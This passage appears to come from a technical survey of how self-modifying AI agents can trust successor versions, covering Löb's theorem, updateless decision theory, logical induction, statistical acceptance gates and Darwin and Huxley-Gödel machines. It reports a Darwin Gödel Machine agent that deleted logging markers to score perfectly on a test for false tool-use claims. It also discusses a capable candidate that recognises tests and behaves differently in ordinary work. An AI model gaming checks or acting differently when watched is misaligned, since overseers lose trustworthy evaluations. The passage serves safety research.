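The gate's rules can change too, but only with the approval of a gate one level up. This prevents a program from removing a check that blocks it. However, a careless change to the higher gate's rules could weaken everything below. Amin leaves several questions open, including which combinations of system and gate cannot work, and the theory of iterated reflection, which studies sequences such as T, T+1 and T+2.

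The rule in this small example would not suit every kind of improvement. Suppose the archive agent's first version read a name as "Smith" and a better version correctly reads it as "Smyth". A gate that admitted only conservative extensions would reject the better version because it changes an existing result, just as it rejects the change that doubles every number. A gate could instead require proof that the new version will never delete a photograph. This would admit the better version, but it would also admit one that reads names less accurately, because the agent cannot prove from its program whether the written name is "Smith" or "Smyth".

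## Trusting later versions by probability rather than proof

The archive agent can't prove that its successor will read "Smyth" correctly, but it could estimate that the successor will get 95% of such names right. Probability suits this kind of question better than proof, and it also avoids Löb's theorem, which does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing this in 2013.

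### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

A version of Löb's theorem for probabilities would be that if an agent can prove "if I give φ a probability of at least 90%, then φ is true", then it can prove φ. This is false for any consistent agent that knows its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. The statement "0 = 1" is a counterexample.

1. The agent can prove that 0 is not 1, so it can also prove that it gives this fact a probability of at least 99%.
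2. It can therefore prove that it gives "0 = 1" a probability of at most 1%.
3. So it can prove that the statement "I give '0 = 1' at least 90%" is false.
4. In ordinary logic a false statement implies anything, so the agent can prove "if I give '0 = 1' at least 90%, then 0 = 1".
5. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the agent could now prove that 0 = 1, which it has already disproved.

An agent that relies on proof alone can't get this far, because it would have to prove that it will never prove "0 = 1", and no consistent theory of the relevant kind can prove that about itself.

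The usual proof of Löb's theorem also fails in this setting. It requires that when a theory proves a statement, it can also prove that it has done so. But an agent that assigns a statement 90% probability may be certain only that it assigns more than 89.9%. The proof requires this margin to be zero, not just arbitrarily small.

None of this gives the agent a reason to trust its successor. The agent trusts itself about "0 = 1" only because it knows it will never believe that statement, and this doesn't help with a faded surname. Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong did not go on to prove that any agent would leave its later versions alone. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* introduced a system whose probabilities can describe themselves, but warned that the Löbian obstacle remained unresolved. Researchers still needed a version of the system that a computer could run and a worked example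 of an agent using it to modify itself.

### Updateless decision theory

Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which an agent does not want to modify itself. They define trust relative to a set of possible changes. The archive agent might trust its successor if the only change it could make were to switch the successor off, but not if it could also give the successor a better index.

Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An ordinary agent updates its beliefs on what it has seen, then takes the action that looks best. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. The standard example is a bet with someone who can predict the agent perfectly. The predictor tosses a fair coin and, on heads, asks the agent for $10. On tails, he gives the agent $100, but only if it would have paid the $10 on heads.

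Before the coin toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. Once the coin lands heads, paying only loses money, so an ordinary agent refuses. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would become an agent that pays. An updateless agent pays without needing to rewrite itself.

However, an updateless agent judges every action by the beliefs it started with. The fifth archive agent could still respond to new evidence, but the first agent's beliefs would determine which response was best. This would be true even for things the first agent could not describe, such as the parish clerks' marginal code. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* says that the theory works well when the decision problem is well defined, but that in some senses it does not learn. A reply to *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* objects that updatelessness protects an agent from being harmed by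 what it learns, and doesn't mean refusing information.

### Choosing the whole policy at once

UDT 1.1, Dai's revised theory, selects a complete policy in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. For any such policy, they construct a matching policy without the self-modification. If the original policy has a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron, the matching policy has the robot only pretend to do so and later choose the actions the rewiring would have forced.

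The twin does equally well if the world is fair, meaning that an agent's results depend on what it does and not on how it decides. In a fair world, an agent may do worse because it walks east, but not because it is written in C++. Some assumption like this is needed, because in an unfair world an agent could do worse just because it stayed the same.

Demski and colleagues do not find this theorem very satisfying, because a single calculation settles every choice and no version has to rely on another. The archive agent would have to decide in week 1 how to read every smudge it might ever see, which no real agent could do. The fairness assumption also rules out the archive agent's main reason for rewriting itself, since it requires the agent's twin to read faded ink just as well without the rewrite.

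### How versions with the same goal can distrust each other

Dai's original theory, UDT 1.0, selects one response at a time and treats the agent's other responses as uncertain. This is more realistic, but it allows versions with the same goal to work against each other.

Demski and colleagues describe an agent that must press a red or green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks it to choose again. The agent knows the payoffs throughout.

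| | Green on second turn | Red on second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Green on first turn | $10 | $0 |
| Red on first turn | $0 | $5 |

If the agent thinks its other press will be green with probability p, pressing green is worth 10p dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1−p) dollars. It therefore presses green only if p is more than one third. An agent that expects red presses red both times, so its expectation is correct.

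Now suppose that on its first turn this agent can also fix its second choice. It will force the second press to be green, press green now and collect $10. The agent wants the same money on both turns, but on its first turn it would change how it chooses on its second, so it doesn't trust its later self.

The trap depends on the erased memory. If the agent could see on its second turn that it had already pressed green, it would have good reason to press green again. The archive agent keeps records, so its later versions can usually fit in with what the earlier ones did. This is harder for the earlier versions because they cannot see what the later ones will do.

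Distrust can persist even with perfect records. Suppose the archive agent has γ = 0.9 and can use an old method worth 0.5 a week or a new one worth 0.8. Each version believes that if any version adopts the new method, all later versions will discard the results and never do anything useful again.

| Choice | Value this week | Value of each later week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
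| New method, if later versions punish it | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| New method, if later versions accept it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8 |

Every version sticks to the old method, so none discovers whether the belief is true. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, because no version can do better by changing only its own choice. But the equilibrium depends on a threat that later versions would have no reason to carry out. A version that found the new method already in use would earn 0.8 that week by continuing with it and nothing by punishing its predecessor. If each version knows that its successors will reason like this, it can safely switch. The threat is more credible if the designers gave every version a fixed rule against departing from established methods.

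Some plans need the cooperation of every later version. Suppose a safe plan is worth 5 whatever the successors do, and an ambitious one is worth 10 if they all follow it and nothing otherwise. With one successor, the agent should choose the ambitious plan if it is more than 50% confident that the successor will follow it. If the successors choose independently, the agent needs 87% confidence in each of five successors, or almost 99% in each of fifty.

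Demski and colleagues first rule out such traps by assuming that if a complete policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each action in that policy also looks at least as good when the agent considers it alone. The button game violates this assumption, because two green presses beat two red ones but a single green press looks worse than a single red one. Under the assumption, an agent using UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since the agent then trusts its choices only because the theorem assumes it thinks well of them.

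### Trusting a rule without knowing its choices

They therefore prove another theorem, in which the agent reasons about its own decision procedure. It knows that it will use UDT 1.0 later, but it doesn't know which actions this will lead to. The theorem again concludes that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, and it needs five assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one situation and cannot force further self-modifications. The archive agent could decide in advance how a later version will treat one particular register if it arrives damp. But its rewrite at week 20 changes how it reads every page, so the theorem does not cover it.
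- Forcing a later response is worth exactly as much as pretending to force it and then responding that way anyway. This fails if the modification uses up resources or might not work. It also fails if someone inspects the program, like the second archive that lends registers only to agents that care about returning them.
- The agent is certain that all its choices will follow its decision rule. The agents that Tětek and colleagues study make small errors of choice, so they could not be certain of this and also be right.
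- The agent is certain that the later response it will select by itself is also the one that goes best with a good choice now. The button game violates this assumption too.
- The agent expects a choice that it leaves to its later self to turn out at least as well as the best choice it could specify now.

Suppose that the archive agent is considering whether to make its later version photograph a damp register instead of transcribing it. The proof runs as follows:

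1. Forcing this is worth the same as pretending to force it today and having the later version photograph the register anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action today and a treatment of the register later.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the later treatment open, provided that its later version will pick the one that belongs to the best combination.
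4. The later version will pick that treatment when it considers the register by itself.
5. The agent knows that its later version will choose in this way, so it gains nothing by forcing the choice.

Step 3 is the hardest to satisfy. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Suppose that photographing the register is worth 7 and transcribing it is worth 6. The archive agent knows that its later version will pick the better option but has not yet worked out which one that is, so it values the open choice at 6.5. It would then gain by forcing its later version to take the photograph. The assumption requires it to value the open choice at 7 or more, as an agent with unlimited computation would.

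This difficulty probably gets worse when the agent has many options and rough estimates of their value. If it estimates the value of a hundred ways to treat the register, the highest estimate is likely to be too high. A realistic estimate of what the later version will achieve then looks low by comparison, so the agent may impose its own choice on a version that would have had longer to think.

The limit of one response per modification is also severe. Demski and colleagues expect they could relax it a good deal, but they expect realistic theorems to keep some limit, especially for agents that learn. An agent learns whether a change was good by observing the results. If the change affects infinitely many later responses, or starts an endless chain of further changes, the agent will not have seen all the results at any finite time. The archive project ends, so its agent could see everything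 a rewrite led to, but only in week 120, when it has no decisions left to make.

### What logical induction offers

To satisfy step 3, an agent would need sensible expectations about calculations it has not finished. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for unfinished calculations. It requires an agent to be at least as sure of any true claim about the 87,653rd digit of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, because the claim about π follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2.

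*Logical Induction* (2016) proposed a theory of reasoning that assigns probabilities to logical statements, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a shorter account. The theory treats an agent's probabilities as prices. If the agent gives a statement a 30% probability, it will buy or sell, for 30 cents, a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. An agent that kept missing a simple pattern would keep losing money to a trader who had spotted it, so a logical inductor must eventually learn every such pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this condition.

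A logical inductor can come to trust statements long before it can prove them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims. After verifying enough of them, Hardy begins to believe new ones whose proofs are far beyond him. The archive agent might similarly come to believe a more capable system whose earlier results it had checked. But the theorem behind this assumes that every statement in the series is provable, so it offers no guarantee if the system starts making mistakes after a long run of successes.

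A logical inductor's present probability for a statement also approaches the average of the probabilities it expects to give that statement later. This is not enough to justify trust. Suppose that the agent gives 50% to the claim that its backup program will never corrupt a file, and that it expects to find out the truth and then become certain of the opposite. On average it still expects to give 50% later, so its beliefs meet this condition, but it has no reason to defer to its later self.

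The self-trust theorem rules this out. Roughly, if a logical inductor learns that it will later give a statement a probability above p, it should already give it at least p. If the archive agent learned that after another month of thought it would be more than 90% sure of the backup program, it should be about 90% sure now, even if it doesn't know what it will discover.

The exact form of this rule would fail for the sentence "my later self will give this sentence a probability below 90%". If the agent learns that its later self will give the sentence more than 90%, it knows the sentence is false and should give it almost 0%. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the paradox by letting the agent see its later probabilities only with limited precision, so that the 90% threshold becomes a narrow band.

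### What it leaves out

The theorem relates a reasoner's beliefs to the beliefs the same reasoner will hold after more thought. It covers an agent that learns, but not one that creates a new version of itself by rewriting its method of reasoning.

A logical inductor's guarantees also apply only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that it may take very long to approach them. An archive agent that rewrites itself five times could be wrong about all five rewrites without contradicting the theorem. A logical inductor also forms beliefs but does not make decisions. An agent choosing between rewrites may need good beliefs about what would follow from something logically impossible, because its own program may already rule out all but one of the rewrites. It is unclear whether a logical inductor has such beliefs.

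Demski and colleagues found further problems when they tried to combine logical induction with UDT. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done little computation yet. An updateless agent that judged every later action by those beliefs would choose its actions on a nearly arbitrary basis.

The updateless agent also has a problem of size. To choose a policy, it must consider the states of belief it might reach, but a sentence listing all its probabilities is much longer than any sentence to which it currently gives a probability. Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for these long sentences that deal with the problem, but the agent can satisfy them by being certain that its probabilities will never change. Demski and Martín Soto worked out a version of UDT for such agents in 2023, but Demski and colleagues consider it a poor one, and it did not lead to a theorem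 about trust.

### Results since March 2025

Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the assumption that self-modifications are a separate class of actions that always work. The agent now considers that any action might disrupt its calculations, as when the Mars rover drives into a rock. In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski calls this an incremental improvement.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* addresses the assumption behind step 3 by allowing the agent to undervalue choices that it leaves open. It claims that the theorem still holds if the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. This would be much more realistic, but an average can hide a few serious mistakes. If the agent undervalued an open choice by 0.5 at each of its five rewrites and made no error in 995 routine decisions, its average error would be only 0.0025.

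Payor (2025) returns to proofs in *Working through a small tiling result*, and suggests that instead of proving safety directly, an agent could prove that its successor will have proofs of safety later.

Demski has moved away from perfecting decision theory, according to *Abram Demski*, his MATS mentor profile. He now studies agents that update on what they learn, using one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent the progress of AI. He asks when one should trust the other. The self-trust theorem does not apply here because it covers only a single reasoner.

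## Testing each new version, and how the risk adds up

An agent that can't prove what its successor will do can still test it before installing it. At week 20, the archive agent could have the candidate transcribe several hundred pages that people have already transcribed, and check the results. It then needs a rule for accepting the candidate. It might demand a proof that the change helps, accept any candidate with a higher test score, or accept a candidate only when its higher score is unlikely to be luck.

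### Accepting only what has a proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the machine must prove that rewriting now is better than continuing with its current code, which would keep searching for an even better rewrite. If the machine's axioms are true, no rewrite lowers its expected utility, however many it makes.

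Such proofs are very hard to find, even apart from the Löbian obstacle. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a new testing tool. The tool may help or confuse the agent, depending on how its language model was trained and on the task.

Moser and colleagues show that a gate that relies on proof must miss infinitely many real improvements. They also prove more generally that no automatic gate, meaning a program that always reaches a decision on whether to accept a change, can accept every improvement and nothing else. Suppose the current version fails a certain task, and a candidate runs a copy of the gate on itself. The candidate is written to fail the task if the gate accepts it and solve the task if the gate rejects it, so the gate's decision is wrong either way.

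Keeping the gate's code secret makes such a candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists. A time limit on candidates removes the problem, because a candidate can't finish running a gate that takes longer than the limit. The gate can then be right about every timed score, though not about what the candidate would do with more time. The theorem also doesn't cover a gate that consults a person.

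### Accepting a better score

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proofs with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Zhang and colleagues began with one coding agent that could edit its own code but not the language model it used. In each iteration, the system picked an agent from a growing collection. That agent studied records of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The modified agent joined the collection if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. The system was more likely to pick agents with high scores and few offspring.

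Over 80 iterations, performance rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems in real Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The system did worse when the original agent made all the changes or when each change had to build on the latest version. Each iteration added one agent to a branching tree, so the best agent may have had far fewer than 80 ancestors.

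These scores don't guarantee anything about the next version. Zhang and colleagues assume that as an agent gets better at the benchmark, it also gets better at modifying itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, uses the quality of an agent's descendants as its guide instead.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also gamed a test in a separate experiment, in which its developers asked it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. The test detected false claims using markers in the agents' logs. One agent removed the code that wrote the markers and got a perfect score without solving the problem. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) addresses this kind of risk by keeping all its safeguards, including a scan for cheating, in parts that the agent cannot modify.

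An earlier system showed that repeated self-modification can make performance worse. In the Self-Taught Optimizer (Zelikman et al., 2023), a language model repeatedly rewrote a program for improving other programs. Performance rose over the iterations with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models.

Even a fair test can mislead an agent that accepts every higher-scoring version. If a candidate is exactly as good as the current version, a noisy test will rank it higher about half the time. An agent that keeps reusing the same test tasks may also adapt to the quirks of those tasks. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) tested the rule of accepting every higher score with two language models on three benchmarks. On average, 45.59% of the accepted changes were not improvements.

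### How small risks add up

Suppose each accepted revision has a 1% chance of being harmful, whatever happened before. The chance that none of n revisions is harmful is then 0.99ⁿ, which falls to half after 69 revisions.

| Accepted revisions | Chance that none is harmful, at 1% each | At 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (archive agent, every 20 weeks) | 95% | 99.5% |
| 59 (every two weeks) | 55% | 94% |
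| 69 | 50% | 93% |
| 119 (every week) | 30% | 89% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

If each revision is ten times safer, the agent can make about ten times as many revisions for the same total risk. Better forecasts gave a much smaller gain when errors doubled with every version.

An agent can keep its total risk bounded over any number of revisions if it allows less risk for each successive one, but not if it allows the same risk every time. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing revision k an error chance of δ/(k(k+1)), where δ is the total risk the agent will accept. Since 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), most terms cancel when added up, and the total after n revisions is δ(1 − 1/(n+1)), which is always less than δ. The revisions don't have to be independent, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

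Suppose the archive agent sets δ at 5% and tolerates a failure rate of 1%. It installs a candidate only if the candidate completes a series of randomly chosen test pages without a serious mistake. A candidate that fails on 1% of pages or more has at most a 0.99ⁿ chance of passing n tests, so the agent needs to run enough tests to bring 0.99ⁿ below the allowance for that revision.

| Revision | Allowed error chance | Faultless tests needed | Chance that a version failing on 0.1% of pages passes |
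|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 370 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 770 | 46% |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 1,220 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 1,670 | 19% |

The number of tests grows slowly, by about 460 for each tenfold increase in revisions, but the test also rejects a growing share of good candidates. By revision 100, it rejects 70% of candidates whose failure rate is a tenth of the maximum the agent allows.

The agent must also count the candidates it rejects, because testing each one was another chance for error. If it tries ten candidates for each one it accepts, its fifth accepted rewrite may be its fiftieth attempt and require about 1,080 tests without a failure. If it knew in advance that it would make exactly five attempts, it could allow a 1% chance of error on each and run about 460 tests each time.

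### What a statistical guarantee costs

Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine requires evidence that a candidate is better than the current version, which is harder to obtain than evidence of a low failure rate. At each attempt, the agent finalizes the candidate and sets aside part of the risk budget before drawing new test tasks. It then runs both versions on those tasks and accepts the candidate only if a version no better than the current one would be sufficiently unlikely to do so well. If the total risk budget, δ, is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change, over any number of versions, improves the chosen score.

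For a general-purpose test, Wu and colleagues give a number of paired tests that is enough to make acceptance likely:

n > (2/μ²)·(√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Here μ is the true improvement, α the allowed chance of error, and β the chance of missing the improvement. At the tenth attempt, a candidate that is ten percentage points better needs about 3,700 paired tests to have a 90% chance of acceptance. One that is only one point better needs about 370,000.

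In one of their simulations, an agent adjusted the settings of a program that calculates integrals, over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When the agent accepted changes after a quick test on eight tasks, 76.5% of runs included a harmful change, and the final success rate was 75.8%. With the statistical test and risk budget, no run included a harmful change and the final success rate was 77.7%, but this took about nine times as many evaluations. The same test with a fixed 5% allowance for every change also avoided all harmful changes, with fewer evaluations.

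In a second simulation, the risk budget cut the share of runs with any wrong acceptance from about 4% to 0.2%, but nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect. When the largest available improvements were small, the budget also reduced the number of useful changes the agent accepted per run from 1.3 to 0.32.

Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. They compared the current and proposed versions on 25,000 random draws from a fixed pool of images. The first proposal got 3,941 images right that the current version got wrong, and the reverse happened for 954, so the system accepted it. The second proposal had looked 0.4 points better during development, but its counts in the final test were 401 and 405, so the system rejected it. This demonstration had only two attempts and doesn't test the long-run guarantee. A revised version of the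 paper no longer treats some positive results from earlier experiments as certified improvements, because the published bounds don't support them.

Gao and colleagues use a weaker guarantee to accept more improvements. Their method, TRUST, limits the average share of accepted changes that make the agent worse by more than a set tolerance. After each accepted change, later tests can be less strict, because one mistake among ten accepted changes is a smaller share than one among two. In their experiments, the share of accepted changes that were not improvements fell from 45.59% to 2.78%. The final gain averaged 24.84 percentage points, the highest of the methods compared.

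A limit on the share of bad changes may not be enough for an agent that could do permanent damage. If the archive agent accepts five rewrites and the limit is 5%, the chance that at least one is bad may be as high as 25%. Losses within the tolerance can also add up, since five changes that each lose just under one point could together lose nearly five. TRUST's guarantee depends on an assumption about how much the agent benefits from reusing test tasks.

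### Checking what already worked

A change can raise the overall score while breaking something the agent used to do well. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) attributes this partly to choosing changes by measured performance, which can favour changes that suit the test or make the agent forget old skills. An agent's harness is everything around the language model that helps it work, such as its prompts, tools and code. In May 2026, *Code as Agent Harness* still listed separate tests for lost abilities and ways to return to an earlier version as future work.

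Several systems from 2026 make such checks. Self-Harness (Cai and colleagues) accepts a change only if it improves total performance on at least one of two sets of tasks without lowering it on the other. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Recuris, which rewrites an agent's stored skills and the rules for using them. Recuris accepts a change only if it fixes the tasks that prompted it without worsening results on a separate set. It improved task success in 35 of 37 combinations of model and benchmark. On a retail customer service test, it raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 58.3% to 76.1%. These figures compare the whole system with the model alone, so they don't measure how much the check contributed.

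Protecting old abilities can also stop progress. Cai and colleagues propose a rule that approves a new version only if its measured gain on failed tasks outweighs the largest change the rule permits on tasks the agent already solves, plus measurement error. Suppose every task is either right or wrong, the permitted change averages five percentage points, and measurement errors total two. Once the agent solves about 93% of its tasks, only about seven points are left to gain, so the rule can't approve any candidate, even one that would lose nothing. Measuring each candidate's actual losses allows further progress, but confirming smaller gains can require more testing.

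### What the tests miss

All these guarantees depend on the test tasks resembling the tasks the agent will face later. The archive agent could draw 770 pages from the registers it has opened without seeing any of the Latin that later registers might contain. Cai and colleagues extend their guarantee to changing tasks by subtracting the accumulated change in the mix of tasks from the guaranteed gain, so a large enough change leaves no guaranteed gain.

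A risk budget limits the chance of accepting a bad version, but not how often an accepted version fails. A version with a failure rate just under 1% passes the archive agent's test. If the agent does one delicate job each week, such as handling a fragile register, it has about an 18% chance of at least one failure in the 20 weeks before its next rewrite. If every version has a similar failure rate, the chance over the whole project is 70%.

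More tests won't help if a candidate can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently. Moser and colleagues' candidate is an extreme case, because it fails exactly when the gate accepts it. A more capable agent might recognise a test more simply, for example by noticing that people have already transcribed the pages. It could pass all 770 tests while following a different policy in ordinary work. The statistical guarantee would then fail because the test results would no longer be a fair sample of the agent's behaviour.

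*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that "self-improvement is only as real as its verification". It describes people as the last resort for checking open-ended research, where automatic tests are least reliable.

### Whether improvement can continue without limit

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) studies whether an agent can keep accepting safe changes forever while its total risk stays bounded. Suppose a gate judges whether each change is safe by measuring some of its features. If safe and unsafe changes overlap on these features, a gate that accepts fewer unsafe changes must also accept fewer safe ones. Scrivens proves that if the risk allowance shrinks like 1/k², as in the budget above, the expected number of safe changes accepted stays finite, even over an endless series. This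 result does not apply to some allowances that shrink more slowly, but progress under them is still slow.

For example, suppose safe and unsafe changes differ by one standard deviation on average, and the error chances across all tests are allowed to add up to 1. Even if every proposed change were safe, the gate could accept only about 9 of the first 100 on average, 33 of the first 10,000 and 87 of the first million. With a total error budget of 5% spread over five rewrites, the archive agent would have about a 9% chance of accepting a safe candidate at each attempt, so it would accept fewer than one on average over all five.

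This limit depends on how much evidence the gate has about each change. In the same example, four independent measurements would double the separation between safe and unsafe changes, and the archive agent could accept 37% of safe candidates at the same risk. With 16 measurements, it could accept 95%. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent will eventually stop accepting changes if the evidence available for each attempt is bounded and the allowances add up to a finite total. If the agent can keep collecting more evidence for each revision, it can in principle accept an unlimited number of changes while keeping the total risk bounded.

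Scrivens proposes proof as another solution. If a version is safe by a margin m, and changing its parameters by one unit can alter its behaviour by at most L, then every version within a distance of m/L is also safe. A gate can check this distance without error. Scrivens tested the idea on GPT-2, an old and fairly small language model, counting a change as safe if it did not double the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. All 50 sampled changes within the distance were safe, but L was an estimate rather than a proved bound. Of 100 changes outside the distance, 92 were also safe, so the gate would reject many harmless changes.

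More importantly, the theorem about this gate concerns the number of safe changes, whether or not they improve anything. An archive agent could accept an endless series of small changes near its first version without ever learning to read Latin. To move further from that version, it would have to prove that a more distant version was safe and measure distance from that one instead.

A maximum score also limits improvement. An agent that reads 80% of pages correctly can gain at most 20 percentage points, so the gains in an endless series of improvements must shrink towards zero. By Wu and colleagues' formula, halving the gain quadruples the number of tests needed to confirm it, even if the allowed chance of error stays the same. Shrinking gains would therefore increase the number of tests much faster than the risk budget does, which adds 460 tests for each tenfold increase in revisions.

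## Whether to plan for the next version or for many

Most tests of a self-modifying agent measure how well a new version works, not how good its own successors will be. The two can conflict. Suppose at week 20 the archive agent scores 50 on its test pages and can make one of two changes. Change A adds special rules for the most common handwriting and raises the score to 60, but the rules are hard to build on, so each later version gains only 1 point. Change B reorganises the whole reading program and raises the score only to 54, but each later version gains 4 points.

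| Further versions | A | B, if its later gains are certain | B, at an even chance | B, at one chance in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| 1 | 61 | 58 | 56 | 55 |
| 2 | 62 | 62 | 58 | 56 |
| 3 | 63 | 66 | 60 | 57 |
| 6 | 66 | 78 | 66 | 60 |
| 7 | 67 | 82 | 68 | 61 |
| 10 | 70 | 94 | 74 | 64 |

B catches up at the second further version and leads from the third. If its later gains have only a 50% chance of appearing, it catches up in expectation at the sixth and leads from the seventh. At 25%, B's expected gain is 1 point per version, the same as A's, so it stays 6 points behind in expectation. In general, B leads in expectation after n further versions only if the chance is above 1/4 + 1.5/n, which is 75% for three versions and 40% for ten.

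These figures cover only the last version on each line, but the archive agent's earlier versions do useful work too. With four more rewrites after week 20, the remaining versions would score 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64 under A, and 54, 58, 62, 66 and 70 under B. Both add up to 310. If every week counts equally and B's gains are certain, the two changes are worth the same. Any doubt about those gains, or any discounting of later weeks, favours A. B is better if most of the project's value lies in the water-damaged registers, which the agent is saving for a late version.

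### Reasons to plan one version ahead

The agent can test a candidate for the next version now, but its forecasts for later versions depend on rewrites that nobody has designed yet, and errors in those forecasts may multiply from one version to the next. The number of possible plans also grows quickly as the agent plans further ahead. If the agent can choose among ten changes at each rewrite, it has ten plans to compare for the next rewrite and 100,000 for the next five.

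A successor will also know more. If the first version fixes in detail how to treat a register in week 90, the later version will have to follow that judgement despite being a better reader. Leaving the decision open does little harm if the later version can still make it easily.

### Reasons to look further

Some decisions become hard to change because later work depends on them. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes an agent that can adopt either of two designs from scratch with a small, fixed amount of effort. Later tasks come to rely on stored answers, none of which the agent could infer from the others. Any replacement that must keep these answers without access to the old store has to copy them all, so the effort of switching grows in proportion to their number. The archive agent could adopt either catalogue format in an afternoon in week 1, but by week 60 it might have 50,000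 entries to convert. If the old catalogue stays readable, a small program that looks up entries in it would avoid most of this work.

Other projects pay only late. Suppose a resource costs C to build, saves Δ in each later stage and costs κ per stage to maintain. Sunehag shows that it is worth building if the number of stages H satisfies

H(Δ − κ) > C

For example, the archive agent might spend 25 hours building a reference collection of each clerk's letter shapes, which would then save each version 8 hours and take each version 2 hours to maintain. The collection would start saving time overall during the fifth version. A planner that counted only the next version would weigh 27 hours of work against 8 hours saved, and would never build it.

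A longer horizon doesn't always make the collection worth building, though. If it turned out to be useful only in stages 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the total work saved would grow more and more slowly, and maintaining the collection would eventually take more work than it saved.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

Zhang and colleagues designed the Darwin Gödel Machine on the assumption that better coders are also better at improving themselves, since self-improvement is a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) and found that the agents with the best scores often had disappointing descendants.

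They use the term metaproductivity for an agent's ability to improve its skill at self-improvement, which leads to better performance by distant descendants. To measure it, they borrow the biological idea of a clade, a common ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's clade-metaproductivity (CMP) is the expected performance of the agent that the system would finally select from its clade. If it selects the one that truly performs best,

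CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)]

where a′ ranges over agent a and all its descendants when the search ends, and U is the share of tasks that an agent solves. The value depends on how much time remains. In the example with certain gains, A and B both have a CMP of 62 if two further versions will follow, but with ten to come A has 70 and B has 94.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates an agent's CMP by pooling test results across its clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 20 of 50, while another solves 5 of 10 and its descendants solve 33 of 50. The first agent has the better score, but its clade has solved only 26 of 60 tasks, compared with 38 of 60 for the second. HGM will usually choose the second agent as the parent of the next version. It chooses partly at random, so that clades with few results still get a chance, and relies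 more on the estimates as its budget runs out.

Pooling helps because each agent gets few tests. HGM adds a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests it has about 55 agents, or roughly 15 tests per agent.

To check the estimates, Wang and colleagues compared them with the best average score any of an agent's descendants reached. They did the same for the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, another coding agent that rewrites itself, which both rely on the agent's own performance. The weighted correlations give more weight to predictions based on more tests.

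| System | SWE-bench Verified, weighted | SWE-bench Verified, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| HGM | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

An agent's own score therefore only weakly predicts how good its descendants will be. A correlation of 0.444 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how good the best descendants became. HGM's advantage is large in three of the four columns and small in the unweighted results for SWE-bench Verified.

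HGM also had more information. Wang and colleagues removed the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant from its estimate, but HGM could still use results from the other branches. It predicted how one part of a family would perform from how other parts had performed, so the correlations don't show that anyone could recognise a good ancestor before it had descendants.

### How much this improves the final agent

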